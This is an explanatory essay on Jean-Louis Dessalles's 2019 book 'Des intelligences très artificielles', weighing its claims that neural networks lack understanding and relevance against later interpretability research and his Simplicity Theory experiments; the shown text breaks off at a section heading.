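# "Des intelligences très artificielles": Jean-Louis Dessalles's case that AI does not understand

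## The book, its author and the French debate it entered

*Des intelligences très artificielles* ("Very artificial intelligences") is a French book about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers, published in Paris by Odile Jacob in 2019. Its author, Jean-Louis Dessalles, argues that the neural networks behind the AI boom of the 2010s perform tasks that require intelligence in humans but understand nothing of what they process. In his view, they lack common sense, the everyday knowledge and inference that people use without effort, and cannot tell what is relevant. He considers fears of a machine takeover largely fantasy.

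Dessalles is an associate professor at Télécom Paris, an engineering school. According to his Télécom Paris biography, he entered the École Polytechnique in 1976, graduated from Télécom in 1981, took his doctorate in 1993 and obtained the habilitation, the French qualification for directing research, in 2008. He uses AI to study conversation. He asks what makes a remark worth making, why some stories interest a listener and others do not, and how human language could have arisen. In his work on the origin of language, he treats speech as a social signal and tries to explain why potentially selfish speakers should be honest with one another. His best-known book in English, *Why We Talk* (2007), is on that subject. He has also spent more than a decade on Simplicity Theory, a formal account of relevance.

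His tests for machines come from this work. Many of them check whether a program would notice something that a person would remark on at once, such as a face with a missing eyebrow.

After the book came out, Dessalles (2019) published a shorter English version of its case for academic readers, *From Reflex to Reflection*, in the journal *Philosophies* on 24 May 2019. The paper lists ten limitations of deep learning and proposes two mechanisms to repair some of them. In 2021 he returned to the subject for a wide public in the article *Is there intelligence in artificial intelligence?*, and by then he also had to account for the large language model GPT-3.

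### Neural networks, and what had changed by 2019

A neural network is a program that contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. No programmer chooses their values. A training procedure sets them, by repeated correction on examples, until the program's outputs fit the examples. The basic unit, or "neuron", does very little. It takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

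y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that labels pictures, the first layer receives pixel values and the last gives a score for each possible label, such as "horse" or "boat". During training, a formula called the loss function expresses the gap between these scores and the correct label as a single number, and the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that number. Learning is called "deep" when the network has many layers.

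Julia and Khayat (2019), in *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, give a toy example in which a network is trained only on dogs and snakes, using a count of paws and a reading for scales as inputs. The network will probably label a new dog "dog" and a new snake "snake". If it is given a crocodile, which has both feet and scales, its answer will be close to fifty-fifty because it has only those two labels to choose from.

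Dessalles calls what such a network does "matching", by which he means that it pairs an input with the output that went with similar examples in training. In the 2021 article he adds that the matching is continuous, meaning that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The method is useful only because of this continuity, which lets the network correctly label a horse that appeared in no training picture, or one in a grainy photograph.

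The idea was old by 2019. Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, in 1957, and enthusiasm for the approach had since collapsed twice, in the early 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Julia and Khayat credit the revival to the mass of data on the internet and to graphics chips, which suited the arithmetic of networks and became much easier to program for it in 2006. The event most people in the field remember came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Dessalles (2019) began his May talk, *Contrasting artificial intelligence with human intelligence*, with the network's dimensions: 1.2 million training images, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. That is fifty parameters for every image, which raises the question of whether the network simply memorised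 them. In 2021 Dessalles described such learning as "almost by heart", because a network also fills in the gaps between its examples.

Go was next. This board game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, trained a program called AlphaGo on 30 million moves from 160,000 games and then had copies of it play each other. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov nineteen years earlier through computing power, without machine learning, so the Go result looked like a different kind of achievement.

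Dessalles's 2021 article presents the public alarm of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates as a reaction to AlphaGo, but all three had spoken up by early 2015, and AlphaGo did not beat a professional until that autumn. In his own talk, Dessalles showed a headline from 2 December 2014 about Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. All three men were worried about where the technology might lead, so a reply to them has to address future machines as well as present ones.

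### The French quarrel of 2017 to 2019

The French debate about AI intensified in 2017, and publishers benefited. Fournier (2018) recalls in *Intelligence, Still Artificial* that AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the Go program, was in the news, along with Todai, a Japanese system that outscored 80% of candidates in the entrance exam for Tokyo University. The French government, which already had a report on the country's AI, asked the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani to draw up a national strategy.

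The loudest book in the debate was *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017) by Laurent Alexandre, a trained surgeon who had become a businessman and commentator. Alexandre claims that the minimum IQ needed to stay competitive with AI will rise considerably from the 2030s. He holds that genes determine at least half of intelligence and that school is therefore an obsolete technology. He foresees humanity split between people with very high IQs and people who need a special minimum welfare benefit for the cognitively inferior. In a review of the book, Picard (2018) found some of the forecasts impressive and "probably exaggerated", including the disappearance of orthodontists by 2030.

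Alexandre's argument depends on placing human and machine intelligence on a single scale, measured in IQ, so that one can overtake the other. Picard observes that Alexandre knows the weaknesses of IQ as a measure but builds on it anyway. Of Alexandre's assumptions, Dessalles's work challenges the idea of a single scale most strongly. It is hard to assign an IQ to the network he describes in the companion paper. Dermatologists could respect its skill at detecting melanoma, but it would not detect psoriasis or eczema, because nobody had trained it on them.

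Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who then chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, challenged the forecast itself in *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017). The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines that improve themselves escape human control and understanding. Ganascia calls it a myth presented as science, arguing that it extrapolates from the past growth of computing power and that more computing power does not by itself give a machine aims of its own. The summary of another of his books, *Intelligence artificielle*, already included the idea that people will end up as slaves of their machines among the public's received ideas.

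Dessalles refers readers to Ganascia for a survey of singularity beliefs and instead disputes an assumption behind them. In the companion paper, he writes that many specialists believe a network can learn virtually any task if someone can write down a suitable loss function. If that were so, he reasons, the power of AI would have no obvious limit, and it would be natural to expect the singularity. Dessalles rejects this belief, saying that some tasks that are obvious to small children will stay out of reach for current techniques, however much data and computing power they receive.

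The third book, the engineer Luc Julia's *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"), came out in the same year as Dessalles's. Julia and Khayat's English volume is its translation. Julia claims that the whole field is misnamed. The organisers of a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College chose the name "artificial intelligence" for what they hoped computers would do, but the discipline, in Julia's words, "has nothing to do with intelligence". He would keep the initials and have them stand for "augmented intelligence", a set of tools that help people with particular tasks. Interstices, a French online magazine about computing research, summed up his point as a contrast between today's powerful tool and the AI of science fiction.

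Julia and Dessalles, whose books were both on sale in 2019, agree about the takeover. Both also complain that machines need enormous numbers of examples where a child needs one or two. But they disagree about how networks work. Julia says that a network trained without pictures of cats at night has almost no chance of recognising a cat at night. Dessalles says that image networks respond mostly to differences between pixels, so they can still classify an image as a cat when it is much brighter or darker than the training pictures. Julia also rejects the view that deep networks' decisions can't be explained, since engineers know how to change the variables and so the outcome, whereas Dessalles calls these networks black boxes.

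The larger difference is over what AI is for. Julia holds that a program is never more than what its programmers have decided it should be, and so can never be intelligent. Dessalles thinks that true artificial intelligence is a proper scientific goal, and he shares it. On a slide of the May 2019 talk that introduces his work, he writes that his "grail" is to "reverse-engineer the human mind". The talk opens and closes with a question in French, which he evidently took seriously, about whether it is not a bit "religious" to think that no loss function could ever replace human intelligence. He responds by specifying what is missing. The companion paper describes two mechanisms that engineers might add to neural networks. One detects when a situation is simpler than expected. The other, which he calls contrast, compares a thing with what is typical of its kind and keeps the difference. He does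 not want to return to the older AI based on hand-written rules and symbols, and notes that its limits are well known.

This makes Dessalles's position easier to refute than Julia's. Dessalles names tasks and says why a network will fail at them, whereas Julia objects to a word, so no test result could refute him. Dessalles admits that many of the failings he lists were already familiar to critics of deep learning, and he cites the American psychologist Gary Marcus for a recent inventory. His explanation that networks lack certain mechanisms is more his own.

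### The plan of the book

Ghiskier and Moulai (2020) review the book in *Des intelligences TRES artificielles* and describe six chapters and a final part. The first chapter, on the promises of artificial intelligence, collects failed forecasts. Its main example is Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who announced in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human task within twenty years. Dessalles attributes the failure mainly to machines' lack of common sense.

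The second chapter covers the feats of what Dessalles calls numerical AI, which works by adjusting numbers. It traces the history of the techniques and explains how a network can learn without a human telling it what to do at each step. Ghiskier and Moulai warn that the chapter is hard going at first but necessary for following the rest of the book.

In chapter three, Dessalles tries to separate the short-term problems that AI poses for society from science fiction. The chapter comes before his main argument about understanding, so readers worried about a machine uprising reach that topic early but find his deeper reason not to worry only later.

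Dessalles begins to explain that reason in chapter four, titled "L'IA zombie: savoir-faire sans rien savoir", roughly "Zombie AI: know-how without knowing anything". A zombie in his sense does intelligent tasks by reflex alone. Chapter five, "Du réflexe à la réflexion", contrasts these reflexes, which training fixes in advance, with reflection, which works out an answer when the question comes up. The companion paper takes its title from the same pair of words.

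In chapter six, Dessalles asks what intelligence means and separates two aims that people confuse when they talk about AI. One is for a machine to carry out intelligent tasks, such as diagnosing melanoma, which neural networks could already do in 2019. The other is for it to "se montrer intelligente" (show itself intelligent). The second is more likely the one Dessalles cares about, given what he says elsewhere about his own research, though Ghiskier and Moulai make it sound like the lesser ambition by paraphrasing it as aping intelligence.

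In the final part, "Perspectives", he concludes that current conceptions of AI are not enough to produce a real intelligence. According to the companion paper, the two mechanisms he proposed instead had by then led to some implementations but existed "mostly on paper", and how to couple them with a trained network still needed research.

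## The cat recogniser, the sum and the dead animal: does AI understand?

Chapter four of the book opens with a planet that moves around the Sun in an ellipse, though nobody would think that the planet is intelligent or knows what an ellipse is. Dessalles then asks whether a neural network that labels a photograph "cat" knows that it has recognised a cat, or even what a cat is. Ghiskier and Moulai, who quote the passage, report his answer that the AI people were so excited about is in many respects a zombie.

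The planet on its own proves rather little. It shows that a thing can behave exactly as a concept requires without having the concept, but not that a neural network is in the same position. For that Dessalles needs more premises, and he supplies them in the companion paper and the 2021 article. (The paper can't simply stand in for the book, since Dessalles told its referees that much of its content is not in the book.) Put together, the argument runs like this:

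1. A system can behave as a concept requires without having the concept.
2. A neural network works by matching, and training has fixed its matches before any question arrives.
3. Someone who knows what a thing is can work out what follows from it when a question comes up.
4. Matches fixed in advance cannot do that work.
5. So a neural network does not know what it is handling, however well it performs.

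The planet example establishes the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is a claim about what networks can't do, so experiments can provide evidence against it.

### Why a network recognises a horse it has never seen

Suppose one pixel of a horse photograph gets brighter by a small amount ε. A unit in the first layer multiplies that pixel by a weight w, so its sum changes by wε. The function f that the unit applies to the sum has no jumps, so its output also changes only a little. The same happens in each later layer, and the final score for "horse" might drop from 0.93 to 0.92. The program picks the label with the highest score, which is still "horse".

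That explains why the network can handle a grainy photograph. Recognising a new horse requires one more step, because photographs of two different horses may share almost no pixel values. During training, the early layers learn to respond to features that pictures of horses share, such as the shape of the head and legs. Measured by those features, the new horse is close to the old ones, so by continuity the network gives it a similar output. Dessalles's 2021 article omits this step, but much of the network's skill lies in what it has learned to treat as close.

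Dessalles says "almost by heart" because a pupil who had learned purely by heart would have no answer when shown a new picture. Doctors, pilots and Go players also often decide by instinct, after years of examples. Dessalles doesn't despise this kind of learning, but he denies that it is the whole of intelligence.

Neural networks suit some decisions well. In the companion paper, Dessalles gives the example of a bank loan. Customers with similar profiles carry similar risks, and the final yes or no adds a single jump to an otherwise smooth function. A criminal investigation is different, because two very similar crime scenes may point to different suspects. Networks can learn functions with a few jumps, but each extra jump makes the learning harder. He also points out that an image network treats everything as more or less a cat. If its output is "dog", it has not judged that the animal is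 not a cat. This is a fair answer to the book's question for the image networks of 2012 to 2019, because they had a score for "cat" and very little else about cats.

### The sum

The next two test cases come from the 2021 article. In the first, Dessalles says that neural networks cannot learn to calculate. Given 32 + 73, a network can only guess, like a struggling student, and is sometimes right. It has seen sums and their answers, but it has no method for working out the answer.

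A system could memorise sums of this size, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many for any training set to cover. Estimating the missing answers from nearby examples helps only up to a point. For example, 32 + 67 is 99 and 32 + 68 is 100, so the result increases by only 1 but every digit changes. Such an estimate will be close to the right answer but won't determine the last digit.

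Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, does half of what this predicts. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount how researchers traced the way the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the result at about 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the result must end in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The first pathway closely resembles the student's guess, but the second supplies the precision that the guess lacks.

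Other networks have learned something more general. The clearest case is a small network that researchers trained on addition with a ceiling p, after which the count starts again, as on a clock. At first it memorised its examples. One researcher left it training during a holiday and came back to find that it now got unseen sums right as well. Neel Nanda and colleagues later took the network apart. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. To turn the result back into a number, it uses several circles that rotate at different speeds k, and in effect gives each candidate answer c the score

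score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where a and b are the numbers to add. On any single circle, several wrong answers may score nearly as well as the right one. Only the right answer scores highest on all the circles at once.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that larger models use circles too. According to a 2026 study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, just 28 neurons in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B handle both plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers turns 14 into February.

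Researchers don't yet agree on a single account. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds across a wide range of models. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) finds that a related Llama model works in four stages. It first represents the form of the sum, then computes the result, represents its digits and arranges the output. Different models may well use different methods, but none of these studies found a model that merely recalls memorised answers.

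So the claim that networks cannot learn to calculate is false. Dessalles wrongly took "fixed in advance" to mean that the answers are fixed in advance. Training can also fix a procedure, which gives answers to sums that were not in the training. A child who learned column addition last year likewise brings a ready-made method to today's sum.

### The dead animal

The second case is that an animal that is dead on Tuesday will not be alive on Wednesday. In 2021 Dessalles wrote that matching programs cannot even guess this. He also contrasted "he still isn't dead", which makes sense, with "he is not still dead", which is odd. "Still" implies that a state held earlier and could have ended, which is true of being alive but not of being dead.

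The two sentences contain almost the same words, so a program that went by resemblance would treat them much alike. Likewise, changing "dead" to "ill" in the question about Tuesday alters only one word, but the animal may then be alive on Wednesday. A program that relies on continuity handles such jumps badly. Stored answers would not help much either, because the questioner can choose any animal, any two days and any wording. In Dessalles's view, the network cannot reason when the question is asked. In the companion paper, he uses an earlier version of the case, about a dead person who no longer eats or sleeps, and gives the further reason that meanings taken from texts are not grounded in perception.

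Current chatbots get the question about Tuesday right and can explain what is wrong with "he is not still dead". By itself, this is weak evidence of understanding, since the article has been online since 2021 and language models train on text from the internet. We can learn more by looking inside a model while it makes an inference that is unlikely to appear word for word in its training data.

Queloz and Beckmann describe such a case, again with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave it a patient who was thirty weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's leading answer was visual disturbances, a good answer because the signs point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The symptoms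 activated an internal feature for preeclampsia, which activated others for its further symptoms. If the model had relied only on words that often occur together, the symptoms should have led straight to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the model's second diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

This is an inference from effects to a cause and then to other effects, made when the question arose. But it is only one inference, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that it justifies trust only for this type of diagnosis. Models also don't reason exactly as people do. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* finds that they can perform feats of reasoning that only humans could once perform, but that they react differently to strategic cues and have different biases. However, Dessalles's claim was about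 what a network could never do, and even a strange way of reasoning is enough to refute it.

### Reflection in written steps

Dessalles could reasonably reply that AI improved because engineers fixed the fault he identified. The networks he criticised answered at once. Today's models often write out intermediate steps first, or run a tool such as a calculator, and they do this when someone asks a question, not in advance. That is much closer to the reflection he called for than to matching.

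The way language models work supports him to some extent. A model produces text in small pieces, each of which takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it must answer immediately, it can do only that fixed amount of computation, whether the question is easy or hard. If it first writes out a step such as "2 + 3 = 5", that line becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can use more passes on a harder problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates this technique to 2022, when users found that models did better at simple logic and mathematics if asked to think step by step. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to do this unprompted.

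AI's record in mathematics is now nothing like that of a student who sometimes happens upon the right answer. Reasoning models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems across several branches of mathematics. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved, in one attempt, the unit distance problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, works with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. A proof that passes is correct regardless of how the model found it.

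But the reply doesn't cover the sum. The 28 neurons in Llama add within a single pass, with no written steps and no tool, so even the reflex contains some calculation.

It also conflicts with evidence that a model's answers often depend little on the steps it writes. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments. In one from 2025, between 30% and 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had already found that strings of dots could serve in place of readable steps. Kambhampati suspects that the steps are like words people mumble to jog their memory, and that the model is doing something between matching and reasoning,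 though closer to matching.

These results count against reading the steps as a record of the model's thinking. They do less harm to Dessalles's reply, which needs only that the answer comes from work done after the question arrives. The dots support him here, because they carry no content and any benefit must come from the extra computing they allow. Kambhampati's hypothesis is a more serious challenge to the reply. He suggests that the extra work is mostly retrieval from a vast store of examples, which would still be matching, repeated many times. The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right about the largest models, whose inner workings the companies keep secret. When Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models collapsed on surprisingly simple problems, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributed this to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have.

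Even if the reply succeeds, it defends only half of Dessalles's position. He was right that answers given in one go are often not enough. But he doubted that more data and computing power would solve the problem, and expected the solution to be new mechanisms on top of the network, such as complexity drop and contrast. Reasoning models, in which Kambhampati says there is "no extra magic", are mostly the old kind of network with further training and their own output as input.

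### What would show that a system understands?

A program could pass every one of Dessalles's tests and still not understand, as the example of a pocket calculator suggests. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) explain that when someone presses 3, + and 5, the machine displays a mark, 8, and the user interprets the marks as numbers and the process as addition. The calculator would find 32 + 73 no harder, and nobody thinks that it understands arithmetic. So the sum was never a good test of understanding, only of whether a network could learn a method, and networks have passed it.

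Failure doesn't settle the question either. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own, some expert and some foolish, until the last panel has to give a single verdict. A model's answer likewise combines the work of many mechanisms of uneven quality. The model may have a sound procedure and still answer badly because other mechanisms outweighed it, or it may reach a correct answer through shortcuts. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found such shortcuts behind high scores on visual puzzles.

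This is also why "matching" is too imprecise a word for Dessalles's point. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Telling her that it is all pattern-matching doesn't help her decide, since good and bad diagnoses both come from pattern-matching. She needs to know whether the patterns follow the way the disease works. Queloz and Beckmann propose to say that a model understands a subject when it contains parts whose structure corresponds to the subject, it reliably uses those parts, and they control its answer. Experiments can settle whether a model has this kind of understanding, which comes in degrees and may be present for one subject but not another.

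If understanding is something a subject experiences from the inside, no test score could show whether AI understands, and perhaps examining its circuits couldn't either. Andler and Khamassi note that AI researchers set this inner side of the mind apart very early, along with consciousness and emotion. A defender of Dessalles could argue that AI lacks this inner experience, but would then give up what made his case interesting, which is that he named things a zombie would get wrong. His tests could not detect a zombie that got everything right.

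Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the planet example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a few examples of a new task, stating the force on a planet at each point, which a system that had grasped Newton's mechanics should have found easy. The network did badly. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense, and it changed from one set of data to another. This illustrates Dessalles's argument well, because the network could predict orbits accurately without understanding what produces them.

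The illustration held for about seven months, until Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it stopped fitting curves and developed an internal representation of Newton's force. Continuity, which Dessalles regarded as a limit on networks, helped this network find the law.

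He could object, correctly, that people who already knew the law chose the changes, though the changes were simple and general and did not contain the law. The comparison with the planet still fails, because a planet follows an ellipse without containing any description of one. Researchers can check whether a network contains such a description, and the answer differed between two networks with the same task.

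## The number sequence, the lottery draw and the missing nose: can AI tell what matters?

Someone who meets a man without a nose recognises a face but also notices what is missing, and will probably tell a friend about it that evening. Dessalles thinks neural networks lack this sense of what is worth noticing. In the companion paper, he proposes two mechanisms to supply it, contrast and the detection of a "complexity drop" (a situation simpler than expected).

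The first manuscript covered these mechanisms in only about a page. One of the journal's referees objected that "quick ideas casually tossed out like this" are not reliable. Dessalles expanded his account of both mechanisms, and the referee then recommended publication.

### The shortest rule for 1223334444

The first test is to continue the sequence 1223334444. Most people answer 55555 and explain that each number n appears n times. *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments* (Saillenfest and Dessalles, 2015) calculates how much shorter this rule is than a list of the digits up to the fifth 5. Choosing one digit out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so listing all fifteen digits takes 50 bits. The rule takes less than 9 bits: three each for the instructions "loop" and "repeat", and log₂ 5, or about 2.3, for the upper limit 5. If the sequence continues to the ninth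 9, the list grows to about 150 bits, but the rule grows by less than one bit.

The length of the rule also decides which answer is right. In his May 2019 talk, Dessalles showed that an online database returned 46 matches for the sequence. In one of them, each n appears as many times as there are ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. There are five ways to write 4, so under this rule the next number is another 4. The digits fit both rules, and people choose "n repeated n times" because it is shorter.

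Dessalles thought networks could not find such a rule, because they match by resemblance. He wrote that a statistical system might continue with 4, 4, 3, 4 just because the sample contains mostly 4s and some 3s. A referee wondered whether 4, 4, 3, 4 also had a pattern. Dessalles also found it hard to think of a loss function that would let a network solve the riddle.

The other referee disputed the claim that networks cannot handle structured patterns, pointing to some success with recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a memory forward, but did not think this did much harm to the paper's main point. Dessalles conceded that networks can detect structures and added a reference. The published paper accepts that they can learn grammatical dependencies, for example, but maintains that they cannot solve problems whose structure is partly new. Its example is a puzzle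 from Douglas Hofstadter: if abc becomes abd, what does ppqqrr become? Most people say ppqqss. They notice that the letters come in pairs and move the last pair on by one, just as the last letter of abc moves on by one to make abd.

But language models are trained with the loss function that Dessalles could not think of. The model gives each possible next item a probability q, and its loss is −log₂ q for the item that comes next. This is also the number of bits needed to encode that item with the model's help. If a model gives the next 5 a probability of one in ten, encoding the 5 takes 3.3 bits, as in the plain list. If it has learned the rule and gives the 5 a probability of 99%, encoding it takes about 0.01 bits. A lower loss therefore means a shorter description, so training rewards a network for finding the kind of rule Dessalles had in mind.

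Current chatbots continue 1223334444 correctly, but they could have learned the answer from the web, as Dessalles noted. The clock-arithmetic network and the new mathematical proofs are better evidence, because there was no answer to copy. The shortcuts that Melanie Mitchell found are counterevidence. A model may use a rule that fits the examples but is not the one a person would name, and that rule may fail on the next puzzle.

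### A draw that is too simple

A short description is not enough to make something interesting, since a blank sheet of paper is easy to describe and nobody remarks on it. Simplicity Theory, Dessalles's account of relevance, therefore compares two complexities. Dessalles (2008), in *SimplicityTheory*, gives the formulas:

U = Cw − C

p = 2^(−U)

Cw is the generation complexity, the length in bits of the shortest account of what had to happen for the situation to arise. If a visitor finds a house by chance after five junctions, each with three ways onward, Cw is 5 × log₂ 3, or 7.9 bits. C is the description complexity, the length in bits of the shortest description available to the observer that singles out the situation. U, the unexpectedness, is the difference between the two, and p is how probable the event seems once it has happened.

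A lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible draws, so any of them takes log₂ 13,983,816, or about 23.7 bits, to generate. (The calculation in this paragraph is an illustration, not Dessalles's own.) An ordinary draw such as 14, 24, 36, 38, 42, 44 takes about as many bits to describe, because there is no shorter way to pick it out, so its U is near zero and its p is near 1. The draw 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 takes just as many bits to generate, but it can be described as a run with a given first number. A run can start at any of 44 numbers, so giving the first one takes 5.5 bits, and naming the pattern takes a few more. U is therefore at most about 18 bits, which makes p at least one in 260,000.

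Dessalles's own figures are more extreme. The table in SimplicityTheory's *Simple structures seem unexpected* lists the run from 34 to 39 as a million times less probable than an ordinary draw, and the run from 1 to 6 as eight million times less probable. The second run seems less likely because its first number is simpler to describe. *A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability* (Dessalles, 2011) compared such predictions with people's preferences among lottery sequences. People find 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 less striking than 1 to 6, and the theory's explanation is that the description of the first sequence must also include the step of 3.

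Dessalles says that probability theory does not predict this effect. That is true of single draws, which are all equally likely. But 44 of the possible draws are runs, so the chance of getting some run is about one in 318,000, or 18.3 bits. This is exactly the example's U before subtracting the bits needed to name the pattern. Simplicity Theory adds a reason why people group 22 to 27 with the other runs and not with any other 43 draws. People use groups that have short descriptions, and the bits needed to describe the group reduce the surprise.

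The same subtraction is meant to explain what people talk about. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (Dessalles, 2011) defines a situation as relevant if U is greater than zero. Suppose a 40-year-old woman in a distant country died last week. Picking one week out of 40 years takes about 11 bits, but picking one woman out of seven billion people takes 33, so U is 11 − 33 = −22, and people don't talk about her death. If she was a neighbour or a celebrity, her description is much shorter, and U may be positive.

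*Relevant situations are unexpected* (Dessalles, 2008) gives the example of Dessalles discovering that his next-door neighbour owned an electric car, which was still rare in 2015. He told his family at once. The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber had proposed that a remark is relevant when the hearer can easily infer new things from it. Dessalles objects that he had inferred almost nothing from the car. His theory instead explains the remark by the car's rarity, which raises Cw, and the neighbour's closeness, which lowers C. It also covers replies. Answering that the neighbour works for an electric car company is relevant because it makes the event easier to generate and so reduces U.

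### Do people judge this way?

In *Understanding Narrative Interest* (2009), Dimulescu and Dessalles tested the theory with 18 short stories in French and 95 participants, mostly engineers and students. Each story had a gap and three ways to fill it, ranked by interest according to the theory. Participants saw two of the three and chose the one that made the story more interesting. In one story, someone buys a phone at 13:00 and then receives an offer from the operator that would have helped pay for it. The offer arrives at 13:10, at 14:00 or two weeks later. If such offers come about once every two months, these versions have 13, 10.5 and 2 bits of unexpectedness. Participants preferred 13:10 to 14:00 by 29 votes to 4, and 14:00 to two weeks later by 28 to 6.

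The version that the theory predicted would come last never came first. The predicted winner came first in 17 of the 18 stories according to the paper's text, but in 15 according to the rankings in its table. Two of the three misses were narrow. In the third story, someone had to pay a 400-euro fine, and participants found an account balance of exactly 401 euros more interesting than one of exactly 400, by 20 votes to 13.

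The experiment's design makes the vote counts less impressive than they look. Dimulescu and Dessalles offered a USB stick to the participants who agreed most with the majority, which gave people a reason to guess what others would choose. Some choices were also easy for any theory to predict, such as whether a slap from a stranger makes a better story than a question about the time. Dimulescu and Dessalles admit that the answers may seem obvious, but they claim that a single principle accounts for all of them.

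Saillenfest and Dessalles looked for a case that would separate complexity from ordinary probability. In their story, Ms Schmidt accuses Mr Durand of copying a passage from her book. For each of six details, participants chose which of two versions made plagiarism more likely. The paper reports 352 participants, although its counts by gender add up to 382. As predicted, people found plagiarism more likely when the books were short, when the passage was long, when it appeared in one piece, and when it came near the start of Durand's book.

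Ordinary probability also predicts the effects of length, and perhaps the effect of splitting the passage. Only the page number separates the theories, because "page 5" is shorter to specify than "page 122" but no less likely. As Dessalles's theory predicts, the page number had a significant effect for Durand's book, but it did not for Schmidt's. Saillenfest and Dessalles suggest that some participants thought a plagiarist would avoid Schmidt's opening pages as too conspicuous, but they proposed this only after seeing the result.

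In *Simplicity Bias in Human-generated Data*, Dessalles and Sileno (2024) studied passwords and numbers that people had already written. Their program measures the complexity of a string with six operations, such as repeating and counting up. It gives 123456, the most popular password on their list, only 10.4 bits, but it gives "qwerty", the third most popular, 36.5 bits because it does not take keyboard layout into account. On the web, round numbers such as 1000 are far more frequent than their neighbours, and recent years are more frequent than earlier ones. Neither of their two models of number simplicity fits the data well. One makes 1111 and 1234 simpler than 1000, and the other makes 500, 1000 and 1500 too simple. *The compositional nature of number concepts*, by Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, independently supports the general pattern, finding that people in six languages use number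 words more often when the numbers break down more simply.

These results also weaken the case against AI. If people's preference for simplicity shapes what they write, a language model trained on their writing can learn some of that preference.

### Two objections to the formulas

The first objection is that nobody can compute C. No program can find the shortest description of every object, because a shorter one may always exist. Dessalles replies that the theory needs only the shortest description a person can find with limited resources. He adds that probability theory has a similar problem, since nobody can compute the set of all people who have had flu.

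This reply makes the theory usable, but it also makes C vary from person to person, which is reasonable in a theory of interest. A draw that matches someone's telephone number is simple for that person and for few others. But the theorist still has to decide how many bits each instruction counts for, and different choices give different values of U for the same run of six numbers. The theory is therefore more reliable for judging which of two events is more interesting than for measuring the difference in bits.

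The second objection is that the probabilities sum to more than 1. Almost all of the 14 million lottery draws are unremarkable and have a p close to 1, so their sum is in the millions. Dessalles accepts this, but replies that only probabilities assigned before an event have to sum to 1, and p applies afterwards. This is consistent, but it means that p measures how remarkable an event seems and is no use for placing bets.

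Saillenfest and Dessalles use the theory to explain why gamblers avoid numbers that have recently won. In a lottery with 1,000 numbers, singling one out normally takes about 10 bits, but a recent winner can be described as "the one from four weeks ago", which may take only 2. A second win would therefore seem too great a coincidence, even though past draws don't affect the odds and the number is as likely to win as any other. A machine with a human sense of relevance would need to keep that sense separate from its estimates of what will happen.

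### The face without a nose

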